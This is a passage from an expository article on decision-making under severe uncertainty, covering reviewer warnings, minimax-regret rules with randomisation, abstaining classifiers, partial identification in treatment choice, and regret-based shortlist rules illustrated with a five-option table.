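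They consider friction legally preferable because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer still has the information in the prediction. But they don't claim it leads to better decisions. A lender who sees the flag might reject an applicant the model would have approved, and if this happens more often to a protected group, friction harms the people it is meant to protect. Reviewers might also ignore the warnings. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required five written warnings to accompany a reoffending score used in sentencing. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these make judges much more sceptical, since people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen.

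### Limiting regret instead

Minimax regret, a less cautious rule, doesn't favour the fallback. Suppose the expected impact of acting is between −a and b, where a and b are both positive. Acting could be worse than the fallback by up to a, and the fallback could be worse than acting by up to b. Minimax regret selects the option with the smaller maximum regret. For the account with bounds of −0.6 and 7.0, that option is suspension. Both banks in the earlier example would suspend it, because swapping the action and the fallback only swaps a and b.

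Randomising can reduce the maximum regret further. If the system acts with probability q, its maximum regret is the larger of qa and (1 − q)b. This is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

$$q=\frac{b}{a+b},\qquad \text{maximum regret}=\frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

The system would suspend this account with a probability of 92%, which would lower the maximum regret only from 0.60 to 0.55. With the weakest evidence considered earlier, where the bounds were −3.6 and 7.0, it would suspend with a probability of 66%, and the maximum regret would fall from 3.6 to 2.4.

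Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, derive a similar rule for classifiers. Their method computes an interval for a score whose sign determines the right class. The classifier assigns a class if the interval lies on one side of zero and abstains if the interval contains zero. Abstaining in that case is optimal under minimax regret when the maximum regret from abstaining is no larger than the regret from either possible mistake. If the classifier can't abstain, it should randomise.

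Their main example is an employer deciding whether to interview an applicant. Suppose the regret is 6 for missing a good applicant, 2 for a pointless interview, and 1 for asking for more information. If the evidence could favour either decision, the employer should ask for more information. If she can't ask, she should invite the applicant with a probability of 6/(6 + 2) = 75%, which gives a maximum regret of 1.5. If she can both ask and randomise, asking is worthwhile only if its regret is below 1.5, a stricter limit than Horowitz and Lee's 2.

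Economists have studied when such randomising is optimal for choosing treatments or policies. Their models include effects that even unlimited data could only narrow to an interval. In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), the minimax-regret rule randomises only if this interval is wide compared with the noise in the data. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) penalises the square of the regret, and its best policy always treats only a fraction of people.

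*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that maximising worst-case welfare often leads to policies that ignore the data completely. That criterion evaluates a whole policy before the data arrive, so the finding doesn't apply directly to a system that updates its lower bounds.

Treating only a fraction of people can be sensible for a public programme, which can then compare the treated and untreated groups. It is much harder to justify to a customer whose account the bank suspended by lottery while leaving an identical one open.

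### Limiting the number of options

If a system hands a decision to a person, it can at least narrow down the options. Maximality may not help, since it can return every option. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, propose rules that return at most a fixed number. One of their examples has five options, whose values depend on which of three states is true:

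| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The credal set contains every distribution in which state 3 has a probability of at most 0.3 and is no more likely than state 1. Maximality removes only option 5. The first of their rules scores a shortlist by finding, for each option on it, the most the person could lose, in expected value, by choosing that option over one left off the list. The score is the smallest of these losses, and the rule returns the shortlist with the lowest score.

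With a limit of one option, it returns option 4, which can be at most 3 worse than any other option. With a limit of two, it returns options 1 and 2. Option 1 could be 4 worse than option 2, but at most 1.4 worse than any option left off the list. Raising the limit from one to two removes option 4, the best single choice.

The shortlist always includes at least one option that maximality would keep, but it can also include options that maximality would remove. A second rule takes each option left off the list and finds the best replacement for it on the list. In Nakharutai and colleagues' experiments, this second rule usually returned only options that maximality would keep. It takes much more computation when there are many options, but the computation is manageable if the shortlist is short.
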